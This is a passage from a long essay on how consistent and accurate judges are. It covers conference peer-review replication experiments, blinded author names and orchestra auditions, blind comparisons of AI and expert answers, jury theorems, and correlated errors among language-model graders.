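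### Two committees for the same paper

Assessors can also prevent memory of the first verdict from affecting the second by giving the second copy of a case to different people. This tests the institution, and the result mixes each judge's consistency with the agreement between judges. The distinction matters little to a scientist whose career depends on getting a paper accepted, because she wants to know whether other reviewers would have accepted it.

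NeurIPS, one of the leading machine-learning conferences, has twice tested whether its verdicts repeat. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they report that 166 papers completed the process. Both committees accepted 22 of them and both rejected 101, but they disagreed about the other 43, or 26 per cent. Each committee therefore rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, though this figure is rough because so few papers were accepted. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that if the review were run again, between 38 and 62 per cent of the accepted papers would get in.

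By 2021 the conference had more than five times as many submissions, and many researchers believed that its decisions had become more arbitrary. That year's chairs repeated the experiment, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* They chose a tenth of the papers at random, found twice the usual number of reviewers for each, and split the reviewers into two committees. They did not tell the committees about the experiment, and they hid it by giving the duplicate copies the ID numbers of withdrawn submissions.

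The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0 per cent. If both had accepted papers at random, at the actual rate of 22.7 per cent, they would have disagreed on 35.1 per cent (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6 per cent. The process was about as noisy as in 2014. In 24 cases, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

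Agreement was worst on the highest honours. One committee picked 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other picked 25, with only three in common. Reviewers also had to flag papers that raised ethical concerns. One set of committees flagged 23 and the other 22, again with only three in common. Chance would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers on the ethics flags, so the flags weren't random, but an author could hardly predict whether reviewers would flag her paper.

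Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. The rate of disagreement falls to 16 per cent if we exclude papers where a committee had marked its decision as easily moved up or down. The chairs also asked the senior reviewers of the disputed papers for their views. In 48 per cent of the answers, they thought the paper could have gone either way, in 45 per cent they stood by their committee's decision, and in only 7 per cent they thought the other committee was right.

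If every paper had one right decision, the committees made at least 203 mistakes in 1,764 decisions, so their accuracy was at most 88.5 per cent. If more than one decision was often acceptable, as the 48 per cent suggests, many of the 203 were not mistakes. Others clearly were, because one committee had missed a faulty proof or an earlier paper with the same idea that the other had found.

The authors may have distorted the result a little. They had to answer both sets of reviews, and in 50 cases they commented only on the copy with the higher score. But the conference accepted only two of those 50 papers, so this can explain very few of the 203 disagreements.

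Cortes and Lawrence also looked for the source of the inconsistency. They treated each reviewer's score as the sum of three parts: the quality of the paper as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's severity or generosity, and her personal opinion of the paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so after they corrected for severity, personal opinion accounted for about half of the variation in scores. In a simulation with three such reviewers per paper, about 63 per cent of accepted papers were accepted a second time. The real figure was about half in both years, so something else, such as the discussions after scoring, probably adds to the noise. More reviewers would help, but each extra one would help less than the one before.

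They then counted the papers' citations over the following seven years. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among rejected papers the correlation was 0.22, which is weak but real. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations are a crude measure of a paper's worth, but reviewers seem better at recognising weak papers than at picking out the best, which resembles Hodgson's finding about wine.

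### Prejudices that repeat

A judge like Anna, who mistook each painter's work for the other's every time, would score well on all of these tests. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would also agree perfectly if both accepted papers based on the number of references.

Prejudice can even raise a judge's CWS index. Suppose four people have committed equally serious burglaries, and a magistrate reads each file twice without noticing the repetition. He sentences them to 24 and 25 months, 24 and 23, 25 and 24, and 23 and 24. His index is 1.3, close to the value for random scoring, as it should be when the cases don't really differ. Now suppose the first two burglars have foreign accents and he always adds 12 months for that. His index rises to 193, because the extra year increases the differences between his sentences for different burglars without making his repeated sentences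 for the same burglar any less consistent.

Cortes and Lawrence go further, arguing that if errors are unavoidable, inconsistent ones may be preferable. When all reviewers dislike a certain kind of paper, none get published, but when reviewers err at random, some get through. This is a good argument for conferences, because rejected authors can submit elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence found that at least 427 of the 1,264 papers rejected in 2014 later appeared in other venues. The argument is much weaker for sentencing, because a burglar can't go from court to court looking for a more lenient magistrate.

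To detect a magistrate's prejudice, an assessor has to change a detail slightly when presenting the same case a second time. If the burglary is the same but the defendant has a different accent, and the sentence changes by a year, the assessor has found the prejudice. A wine competition finds prejudice in the same way when a taster's score for the same wine changes with the label.

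## Hiding names and reputations from editors, juries and tasters

Tasters who are influenced by a wine's label usually don't know it, so asking them is of little use. In the fullest version of the label test, the assessor randomly divides the judges into three groups and gives them all the same work. One group sees it with a famous name, another with an unknown name, and the third with no name. Any difference between the groups' verdicts, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the name. Comparing the first two groups with the third shows how much a famous name helps and how much an unknown one hurts.

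### One paper under three names

In *Nobel and Novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested whether an author's name affects academic referees. They used a finance paper written jointly by a Nobel laureate and an early-career research associate, so they could show either name without inventing an author. They invited more than 3,300 people to review it. Among reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw no name and 65 per cent of those who saw only the associate's.

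Huber and colleagues also found that more people agreed to review the paper when they saw the laureate's name, so the three groups were not quite random by the time they wrote their reports. His admirers may have been especially willing to review it, which could exaggerate the gap, but a 42-point difference would require a very lopsided group of volunteers.

Some of this deference may be reasonable. A referee can't check every calculation, and a laureate's record gives her some reason to trust the rest. Suppose papers by well-known authors average 7 out of 10, papers by unknown authors average 5, and she rates this one 6 from her own reading. In the 2014 NeurIPS data, reviewers' personal opinions and real differences between papers had about the same variance, so she should give her rating and the average for that group of authors about equal weight. Her best estimate is then 6.5 if the author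 is well known and 5.5 if not. She should give the name more weight when her own reading is less reliable.

The averages of 7 and 5 come from earlier referees who also saw the names, so part of the gap may be cumulative advantage, in which early success brings more success whatever the quality. Also, if a referee has already allowed for the author's reputation, an editor who knows who wrote the paper can allow for it again, so that it counts twice.

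An older and more notorious experiment had no comparison group. In *Peer-Review Practices of Psychological Journals* (1982), Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took twelve articles by researchers at prestigious American departments, replaced the names and institutions with invented ones, and sent each article back to the journal that had published it one and a half to three years earlier. Only three of the 38 editors and referees noticed. Nine articles went through review again, and the journals rejected eight of them, often for serious flaws in method.

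The journal that published the experiment printed dozens of replies with it. The most damaging objection was that Peters and Ceci had not resubmitted any articles under their original names, so nobody could say how many of those would also have been rejected. These journals normally rejected about 80 per cent of submissions. If they had decided by lottery at that rate, they would have had a 44 per cent chance of rejecting at least eight of the nine articles, even with no prejudice against unknown authors. If they had been as consistent as NeurIPS, where a second committee accepts about half of what the first one accepted, the chance would have been only 2 per cent. So either psychology referees in 1982 were much less consistent than machine-learning referees are, or something else counted against the articles. It may have been the invented institutions, the delay, or both, since a finding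 that was new in 1979 was less so by 1981.

In everyday publishing, hiding names seems to have a much smaller effect. IOP Publishing, which publishes physics journals, began to encourage authors to remove their names but didn't check whether they had. Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy (2022), in *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities*, followed 156,015 submissions to 57 journals as the policy spread, and measured prestige by how often other researchers had cited the first author. For the least cited authors, the policy raised positive reviews by 2.4 per cent and acceptances by 5.6 per cent. Acceptances fell by 4.6 per cent for authors in the middle and by 2.2 per cent for the most cited, though chance could explain the second fall. These figures average over everyone who submitted, including the many who left their names on, and only 19 per cent of the most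 prestigious authors took theirs off. Few submissions come from Nobel laureates, so Huber's experiment probably shows the effect near its maximum.

Places have reputations too. As Bodington reports, Robert Ashton found in 2014 that judges gave New Jersey wines higher ratings when he said they came from California, and Californian wines lower ratings when he said they came from New Jersey. A real difference between the two states' wines can't explain the result, because he swapped the labels in both directions.

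### Following the manuscripts that editors reject

Swapping names can expose an editor's prejudice but can't show whether she picks good papers. One way to look into that is to follow the papers she rejected. In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping* (2015), Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. They counted how often other scientists cited the 808 that were eventually published.

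On the whole the editors and referees did well. Papers that editors rejected without review later collected fewer citations than papers they sent to referees, and papers that referees scored poorly collected fewer than those they scored well. But the journals had rejected all of the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without consulting a referee.

Journals like these accept so few submissions that one choosing 6 per cent by lottery would miss all of the top 14 about 42 per cent of the time. Missing them all is therefore not as bad as it sounds. The result does suggest that the editors were no better than a lottery at spotting the very best papers, though they were clearly better than one at spotting weak ones. Reviewers at NeurIPS showed much the same pattern.

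Citations are also an imperfect check on an editor, because her decision affects them. A paper in a famous journal gets more readers, and so more citations, than it would elsewhere, which makes the papers she accepted look better. Authors often revise a rejected paper before trying another journal, so a much-cited article may be better than the manuscript she saw. Surveys and papers that use popular methods or belong to large fields also tend to get more citations. An editor of a medical journal may rightly prefer a trial that changes how doctors treat a rare disease to one that a thousand researchers will mention in passing. Comparisons among rejected papers are more trustworthy than those between rejected and accepted ones, because none of the rejected papers benefited from the journal's name.

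### Screens in the concert hall

Music directors once chose most of the players in the major American orchestras, often from the students of a few teachers. In the 1970s and 1980s, most orchestras began to advertise vacancies widely, put players on the selection committees, and hide candidates behind a screen in the early rounds. The Boston Symphony had used a screen since 1952. Some orchestras laid a carpet across the stage so that nobody could identify women by their footsteps. In others, the personnel manager asked women to take off their shoes and made the sound of footsteps for them.

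Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, used orchestras' switch to screened auditions to test whether hiring committees had been biased against women. They collected the audition records of eight major orchestras from the late 1950s to 1995, covering 7,065 musicians and 588 rounds. In their first comparison, women's chance of being hired was 2.2 percentage points lower than men's in fully blind auditions and 0.6 points higher in other auditions, the opposite of what bias against women would predict. They suggested that the screens had attracted more women, including weaker players, but acknowledged that they could not show this from their data.

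They therefore compared the results of musicians who had played the same kind of round both behind a screen and in full view, since each musician's ability presumably changed little in between. The table gives the percentage who succeeded, with the number of appearances in brackets.

| Round | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semifinal to follow | 28.6 (112) | 19.3 (93) | 20.2 (247) | 22.5 (187) |
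| Preliminary, semifinal to follow | 20.0 (20) | 13.3 (15) | 8.3 (12) | 0 (8) |
| Semifinal | 38.5 (65) | 56.8 (44) | 36.8 (68) | 29.5 (44) |
| Final | 23.5 (17) | 8.7 (23) | 0 (12) | 13.3 (15) |
| Hired, whole audition | 2.7 (445) | 1.7 (599) | 2.6 (816) | 2.7 (1,102) |

Women did better with the screen in every row except the semifinals, but the numbers are small. In the finals, four of 17 women won behind a screen and two of 23 won without one. After adjusting for the year, the instrument and other factors, Goldin and Rouse estimated that the screen raised a woman's chance, relative to a man's, by 11 points (standard error 7) in preliminary rounds without a semifinal and by 33 points (standard error 18) in finals. They estimated that it lowered her relative chance by 24 points (standard error 13) in semifinals. An estimate normally has to be about twice its standard error to count as statistically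 significant, and none of these is. Goldin and Rouse call the two positive estimates significant, which is true only by a looser standard. When they pooled three orchestras that had changed their policy, the estimate was 4 points, with a standard error of 4.

Goldin and Rouse suggested that committees may have favoured women in semifinals without a screen, to get more of them into the final. This would explain why women did worse with a screen in that round, and it would mean that a screen can remove a preference for women as well as one against them. Using the audition records and the orchestras' membership lists, they estimated that blind auditions could explain about a third of the rise in women's share of new hires.

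Newspapers repeated the more striking numbers for years. They often said that a screen in the preliminary round alone made a woman 50 per cent more likely to advance, which matches the rise from 19.3 to 28.6 per cent in the table. The data scientist Jonatan Pallesen attacked the study in *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*. He pointed out that the simple comparison favoured men, and that only one of the eight tests in the main analysis gave a probability below 5 per cent. That probability was 0.042, and multiplying it by eight, a standard correction for running many tests, gives about 0.33. Using eight is a little harsh, since the tests cover four rounds, each with and without the adjustments, but multiplying by four still gives 0.17. The statistician Andrew Gelman, quoted in The College Fix's *New research pokes holes in famous study on gender bias*, also found the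 data "too noisy to form any strong conclusions".

The Japan Times' *Blind auditions help women succeed* (2019) defended the research as unlike the laboratory experiments that had recently failed to replicate, because real orchestras had adopted screens for their own reasons. The real-world setting is a good reason to care about the answer, but real auditions can produce noisy data too. The fairest reading is that the records lean towards the screen helping women, but they are also compatible with little or no effect and can't support a claim as exact as 50 per cent.

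Later evidence on another group gives the theory some support. Fang and O'Flaherty (2020), in *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality*, used surnames to identify Asian players in the membership lists of eight orchestras. After allowing for the year and for differences between orchestras, they found that orchestras hired about four times as many Asian musicians with blind auditions as without them, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But they had no records of who auditioned, so they couldn't tell whether committees had become fairer or more Asian musicians had applied. They argue that fairer auditions could also increase applications, because auditioning is expensive and people who expect discrimination don't apply.

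The timing is also a problem. Six of the eight orchestras had screens by 1979, but the proportion of Asian players began to climb around 1985. A violinist in a top orchestra has usually been playing for 25 years or more, so some of the rise is probably due to families who bought their children violins in the 1950s and 1960s.

### Experts who can't tell which answer is the machine's

Blinding also allows a fair comparison between people and AI, since a judge who knew that a machine had written something might mark it up or down for that reason. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), sixteen American professors of contract law wrote questions of the kind students ask after class, and the researchers chose forty. Each professor answered ten that someone else had written, and two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all forty.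 The professors then compared pairs of unsigned answers and chose the one they would rather give a student. They made 2,918 such choices, including some between two AI answers.

The AI answers won 75 per cent of their contests with professors' answers. All sixteen judges preferred the AI answers on average, and the lowest rate for any judge was 56 per cent. Judges flagged 3.5 per cent of the AI answers and 12 per cent of the professors' answers as harmful to learning, though the figure for one professor was about 40 per cent. The AI's advantage was almost as large on invented cases, where there may be no single right answer, as on questions about what a court had held. In Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, Sarath Sanga, a co-author of the study, says that two opposing arguments can both be good, and that the test was whether AI could meet the standard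 lawyers use for one another's arguments.

The judges shared such a standard more on policy questions than on invented cases. If two professors each chose the AI answer three times out of four, independently of one another, they would agree 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The professors agreed about 77 per cent of the time on policy questions, but about 65 per cent on invented cases, which is hardly more than independent choices would produce.

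The professors may have been rewarding polish. The researchers told the AI systems to match the length of the human answers and tidied the formatting of both. They then tried to predict the winners from surface features such as length, structure and confidence of tone. Longer answers did win more often, but the AI answers won more often than these features predicted. So the professors probably preferred something in the content too, unless they were responding to some unmeasured kind of polish. The conditions also favoured the AI, because the professors had about three minutes for each answer and were not supposed to look anything up. The experiment shows that AI beats a hurried professor in office hours, when students ask these questions, but not that it beats the same professor writing with care.

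King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, met that objection by choosing human experts who had time and were well paid. Their 134 human reviews came from a Harvard service that pays outside specialists to read a colleague's draft closely and suggest improvements. Of the authors who answered a survey, 88 per cent had rated the quality of their review as high or very high. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same 124 papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared each pair of reviews twice, with the order reversed the second time (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). A review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times, so it could not win just because it was read first.

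The AI review won every pair. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that one might expect an AI to like AI writing. To test for this, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and, separately, compared only reviews of similar length. The AI reviews still won. Three former editors of leading journals also judged ten pairs each, without knowing that an AI had written one of the reviews, and chose the AI's in 26 of 30 cases. The AI reviews contained about a third as many incorrect claims about the papers as the human reviews did. This is better evidence than the preferences because anyone can check a claim against the manuscript, however well the review is written.

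Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, accepts that language models review papers well but objects to the study's design. He reports that nearly all the papers were quantitative, although King and Worthington describe a wide range. The former editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. The AI judge compared reviews under seven headings, such as methods and framing, which a language model had drawn up and nobody had checked against headings that people would choose. The headings could matter a good deal, since a human reviewer who spends two pages on the one flaw that ruins a paper may lose to an AI review that makes a sensible point under every heading. But they can't be the whole explanation, because the error count and the editors' overall preferences don't depend on them.

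Earlier comparisons were more mixed, partly because researchers used weaker models. King and Worthington cite a 2026 study of 119 manuscripts at *BMJ Open* in which human referees raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, and another at a cardiology journal in which two blinded editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. In a CMU test, OpenAI's older GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6 per cent of papers, a harder standard than beating an average reviewer. None of these studies measured whether authors who followed the AI's advice ended up with better papers. Turner also points out that half of a referee's job is advising the editor on what deserves publication, which the Harvard service didn't ask its reviewers to do.

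### What a blinded judge doesn't know

A specialist can often guess who wrote an unsigned paper from its method, style and citations. Goldin and Rouse thought this was much rarer in orchestra auditions, because each candidate plays set excerpts for only five or ten minutes, and musicians told them that committee members who try to guess are usually wrong. Even so, orchestras seldom use the screen in the final round, and Fang and O'Flaherty note that the winner then plays a trial period with the orchestra in full view. The trial can show whether she fits in with the other players, which a screened excerpt can't.

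A screen also hides useful information. A candidate's training and career can help predict how well she will play over the next thirty years, even when a ten-minute audition doesn't. Droege (2019), in *First Impression Biases in the Performing Arts*, uses a mathematical model in which a committee biased against women chooses whether to see candidates' CVs, and candidates then decide how hard to prepare. If the bias is strong, a very able woman gains from the screen, because preparing well is easier for her than for weaker players and she can be sure that it will count. The committee also gains, because it hears better playing. If the bias is slight, the screen mostly helps weaker candidates, who no longer have to show an unimpressive CV. If barely prepared players can easily sound good on the day, the committee can be better off seeing CVs, even if it is badly biased.

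In art, facts about the maker may do more than predict quality. In *Categories of Art* (1970), the philosopher Kendall Walton argued that the qualities we see in a work depend on what kind of thing we take it to be. He imagined a society that has no painting but makes "guernicas", reliefs with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* and surfaces that jut out in different ways. We see Picasso's picture as violent and full of movement, but people in that society would see a perfectly flat guernica, which might seem cold, lifeless or dull. Walton thought they would be mistaken, because Picasso meant the work as a painting and belonged to a society that had paintings. A judge can't learn this by looking at the canvas, so even a skilled one who knows nothing about its origin may see the wrong qualities in it.

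If Walton is right, judges should know what kind of work they are assessing but not who made it. Wine competitions already do something like this. At the California State Fair, according to Bodington, the judges' forms list each wine's grape, vintage, alcohol and residual sugar, and he thinks it debatable whether such a tasting is blind. These details can keep judges from marking down a sweet wine as a failed dry one, but they may also lead judges to mark down a wine because its grape is unfashionable.

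## When agreement among judges is evidence that they are right

Besides blinding, wine competitions, orchestras and journals use several judges, because they assume that a verdict most judges share is more likely to be right than one judge's opinion. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out the conditions under which this is true.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a vote between two answers, one of which is correct. It assumes that each judge is right more than half the time and that the judges are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100 per cent as the panel grows.

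If nine independent judges are each right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of them is right about 90 per cent of the time. This figure is the sum of the chances that exactly five, six, seven, eight or nine are right. The chance for five is 126 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3⁴, or about 17 per cent, where 126 is the number of ways to choose five judges from nine. With three such judges, the majority is right about 78 per cent of the time. If each of the nine is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 27 per cent of the time, which is worse than a single judge.

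Independence is the harder condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) rejects the common assumption that judges who can't influence each other are independent. A secret ballot stops one judge from copying another, but all of them may have heard the same lying witness, learned the same methods or sat in the same hot room. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the condition "notoriously violated".

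Suppose nine art historians, working in separate rooms, each decide whether a master painted each of 100 pictures. For 80 pictures the surviving documents are genuine, and each historian is right 85 per cent of the time. For the other 20 a dealer has forged the documents, and each historian is right only 10 per cent of the time. Each historian is right 70 per cent of the time overall, but the panel performs very differently from a panel of equally accurate historians whose errors are independent.

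| | Nine independent judges | Nine judges with the same documents |
|---|---|---|
| One judge is right | 70% | 70% |
| The majority is right | 90% | 80% |
| A unanimous verdict is right | 99.95% | 71% |
| One dissenter against eight is right | 0.3% | 21% |

A unanimous verdict from the second panel is hardly better than one historian's opinion, because the forgeries account for so many of the unanimous verdicts. Adding more historians would never raise the majority's accuracy above 80 per cent, because the evidence limits how accurate even a large panel can be.

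The example also illustrates Dietrich's (2008) argument that Condorcet's two conditions, competence and independence, are never justified together. Averaged over all 100 pictures, the historians are competent, but their errors are not independent because they fall on the same pictures. If the honest and the forged documents are considered separately, the errors are independent, but the historians are incompetent on the forged ones.

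### The effective number of judges

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges who would give as much information as the actual panel. For n judges it is n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The panel is worth n judges if their errors are unrelated (r = 0) and only one if they always make the same mistakes (r = 1).

The formula comes from survey statistics. Among n independent judges, the variance of the share who are wrong on a case is one judge's variance divided by n. A correlation of r between the judges' errors multiplies that variance by 1 + (n − 1)r, so the panel is equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. The nine art historians' errors have a correlation of 0.43, which makes them equivalent to 2.0 independent judges. However large a panel gets, it can't be equivalent to more than 1/r independent judges.

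AI developers now often use language models to grade other models' answers, and use panels in the hope that the graders' mistakes will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies. Each read a thousand pairs of sentences and said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent judges.

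A majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0 per cent of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such pair. Rewording the question made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Kohli also tried giving more weight to the better judges. On this and three other tests, the best reliable method closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

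A model counts as wrong if it disagrees with most of the people. Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so nine models that unanimously reject the popular label might sometimes be right. But ambiguity can't be the main reason the nine models are worth so few independent judges, because they were worth only 2.7 even on pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. People did better, with ten human labels worth between four and six independent ones on the three sets of sentences that Kohli used. That comparison slightly favours the people, because their own majority set the standard.

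Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, created ten judges by giving five small open-weight models two sets of instructions each. One set told the model to choose the better of two answers directly, and the other told it to score both answers and then compare the scores. The ten judged 1,133 pairs of answers that had a trusted verdict. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.206, so together they provided about as much evidence as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5 independent judges.

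A panel with a higher effective number of judges can be less accurate. Hossain and colleagues also tested three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on 400 of the pairs. They were right about 92 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for the ten small judges, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. A mixed panel of six leading models and five small ones was equivalent to 3.8. Its majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, against 93.3 per cent for the three leading models, because the extra judges were much less accurate.

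Some of the correlation between the best models may come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong on a few pairs, very accurate judges will all disagree with it on those pairs, and the researchers will count their correct answers as shared mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random errors to the key hardly changed the correlation for the ten small judges. This is less reassuring for the leading models, which make so few mistakes that a handful of bad labels could be a large part of the total counted against them.

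Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the same problem on a much larger scale, with more than 350 models. They counted how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong option. On one collection of questions with four options, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. On a harder collection, mostly with ten options, it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more of their mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

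Random picking is a low standard for judging whether models make similar mistakes, because question-writers make some wrong options more tempting than others. Accurate models may also miss only the questions with the most tempting wrong options, which would make their mistakes look more alike. Either way, a panel of accurate models will sometimes be confidently and unanimously wrong.

### Inferring competence from the answers alone

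All these researchers had an answer key, and without one nobody can calculate how correlated the judges' errors are. Someone assessing wine tasters has only their verdicts, and two tasters may agree because both are right or because both made the same mistake. Anthropologists have a similar problem when they study an unfamiliar culture, because they don't know the right answers to their questions or which villagers know them.

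*Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) introduced cultural consensus theory, which estimates people's competence and the correct answers at the same time. It treats a person's competence as the share of answers they know rather than guess, and assumes that people who know a subject agree about it more than people who don't. For example, tennis players will give more similar answers to questions about the rules of tennis than people who have never watched a match.

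For example, three villagers each answer 200 true-or-false questions about local plants. Eva and Femi give the same answer to 77 per cent of them, Eva and Gus to 68 per cent, and Femi and Gus to 62 per cent. Two people who both guessed would match half the time. Doubling each proportion and subtracting one corrects for this and gives 0.54, 0.36 and 0.24. If the theory's assumptions hold, each of these numbers is the product of the two people's competences. Eva's competence is therefore the square root of 0.54 × 0.36 / 0.24, which is 0.9. Femi's is 0.6 and Gus's is 0.4.

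We can then use the estimates to work out the answers. Allowing for lucky guesses, Eva is right 95 per cent of the time, Femi 80 and Gus 70. If Eva says "true" and the other two say "false", the chance that she alone is right is proportional to 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.057, and the chance that she alone is wrong to 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.028. The probability that the answer is "true" is therefore 67 per cent, although most of the villagers said "false".

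The theory assumes that every question has one answer that holds for the whole group, that people answer independently of each other, and that each person is equally competent on all the questions. Researchers can partly check these assumptions, because if they hold, a single ranking of people by competence should explain nearly all of the pattern of agreement.

To test the theory, Romney and colleagues gave 41 students 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. The competences they inferred without the answer key correlated 0.93 with the students' real scores. They also recovered the right answer to every question but one. Most of the students thought the star of the film *Spartacus* was called Burton, but he was Kirk Douglas.

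Lee, Steyvers and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring Expertise in Knowledge and Prediction Ranking Tasks*, asked 70 students to put things in order, such as American presidents by date. The expertise they inferred from these orderings matched the students' actual accuracy far better than the students' own ratings of their knowledge did. Lee and colleagues warn that the method is unlikely to work when most people share a false belief or when several answers are justified. It also only ranks people relative to one another, so the best person in the group may still be poor.

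Cultural consensus theory measures knowledge of what a group believes, which may be false. Romney and colleagues reanalysed interviews in which 24 people in a Guatemalan town said which of 27 diseases were contagious. Their answers fitted the theory very well. But 17 of the 24 said that polio was not contagious, so the method presumably treated this as the right answer and gave lower scores to those who correctly said it was contagious. Bodington's ratings of wine judges have the same weakness because they depend on how well the judges' scores correlate.

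This hardly matters for manners or the meanings of words, because what the group accepts largely decides what is correct. Some philosophers think that a society also constructs its morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this would be enough for a jury theorem, provided that the society settled its standard before the judges voted. On that view, a person who knows the consensus knows the moral facts. If moral truth doesn't depend on what people think, the consensus may be wrong about it, as it was about polio.

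### Answers that are more popular than expected

Cultural consensus theory needs many questions to find out who is competent. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that needs only one. Each person answers the question and also predicts how many other people will give each answer. The assessor chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

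Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is the state's most famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they can see why others will get it wrong. Suppose six people in ten answer yes and predict 90 per cent yes votes, while the other four answer no and predict 70 per cent. The average prediction is 82 per cent yes, but only 60 per cent vote that way. "No" therefore gets 40 per cent of the votes when people expected 18, so the rule correctly selects it. Weighting votes by confidence wouldn't have helped, because in the real data people on both sides were about equally sure.

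Prelec and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with enough people, the rule selects the answer that the available evidence best supports. The main assumptions are that each answer would be more popular if it were true than if it were false, and that people know roughly how the vote would go in either case, though not which case is real. People must also report their predictions honestly. The rule will fail if the evidence misleads everyone.

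Across 490 questions with known answers, the rule made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a simple majority. The reduction was 48 per cent for state capitals but only 14 per cent for general knowledge. In one test, art professionals estimated the prices of twentieth-century works. The average professional had a 30 per cent chance of putting a work worth about $100,000 above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10 per cent of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, so the majority vote counted that fact once for each voter. The rule corrected for this by accepting a high price when about a quarter of them voted for one.

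Prelec and colleagues suggest using the "surprisingly popular" rule for artistic merit and legal disputes, where nobody can check the answer. That also means nobody can test whether the rule works there, and their own art test used prices, which are on record. People may expect to be in the minority because they know something others don't, or because they belong to a sect. If the sect is bigger than outsiders think, its doctrine will be surprisingly popular.

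### Shared training and lone dissenters

Agreement among judges supports a verdict only if they would have been less likely to agree on it had it been false. Suppose nine tasters learned from the same teacher that cloudiness is a fault, and all of them mark down a cloudy wine. They would have done so whether the wine was good or bad, so their verdicts add nothing to the teacher's opinion. If a tenth taster, who trained elsewhere, praises the wine, the nine votes against her should count as one.

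Judging people by agreement is therefore most unfair to a judge who is better than her colleagues. Kim and colleagues saw this when they used one language model to grade others. It overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct, and it underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong.

Sometimes most judges are wrong and a dissenter is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a test of fifteen models. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. The votes alone did not show which model to believe on each question.

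Most lone dissenters are still wrong. In the table of art historians, the dissenter was right 0.3 per cent of the time if the judges were independent and 21 per cent of the time if they had all used the same documents. A 21 per cent chance is a good reason to ask what she saw, though not to side with her. PsyPost quotes Prelec as saying that "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention". A dissenter who can explain why the others went wrong deserves more attention than one who is surprised to be alone.

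### What makes agreement count

Agreement among judges is good evidence that they are right when any mistakes they made would have different causes. The easiest precaution is to record each judge's opinion before they talk to each other. Discussion can make each judge better informed, but it also gives them the same information and the same mistakes.

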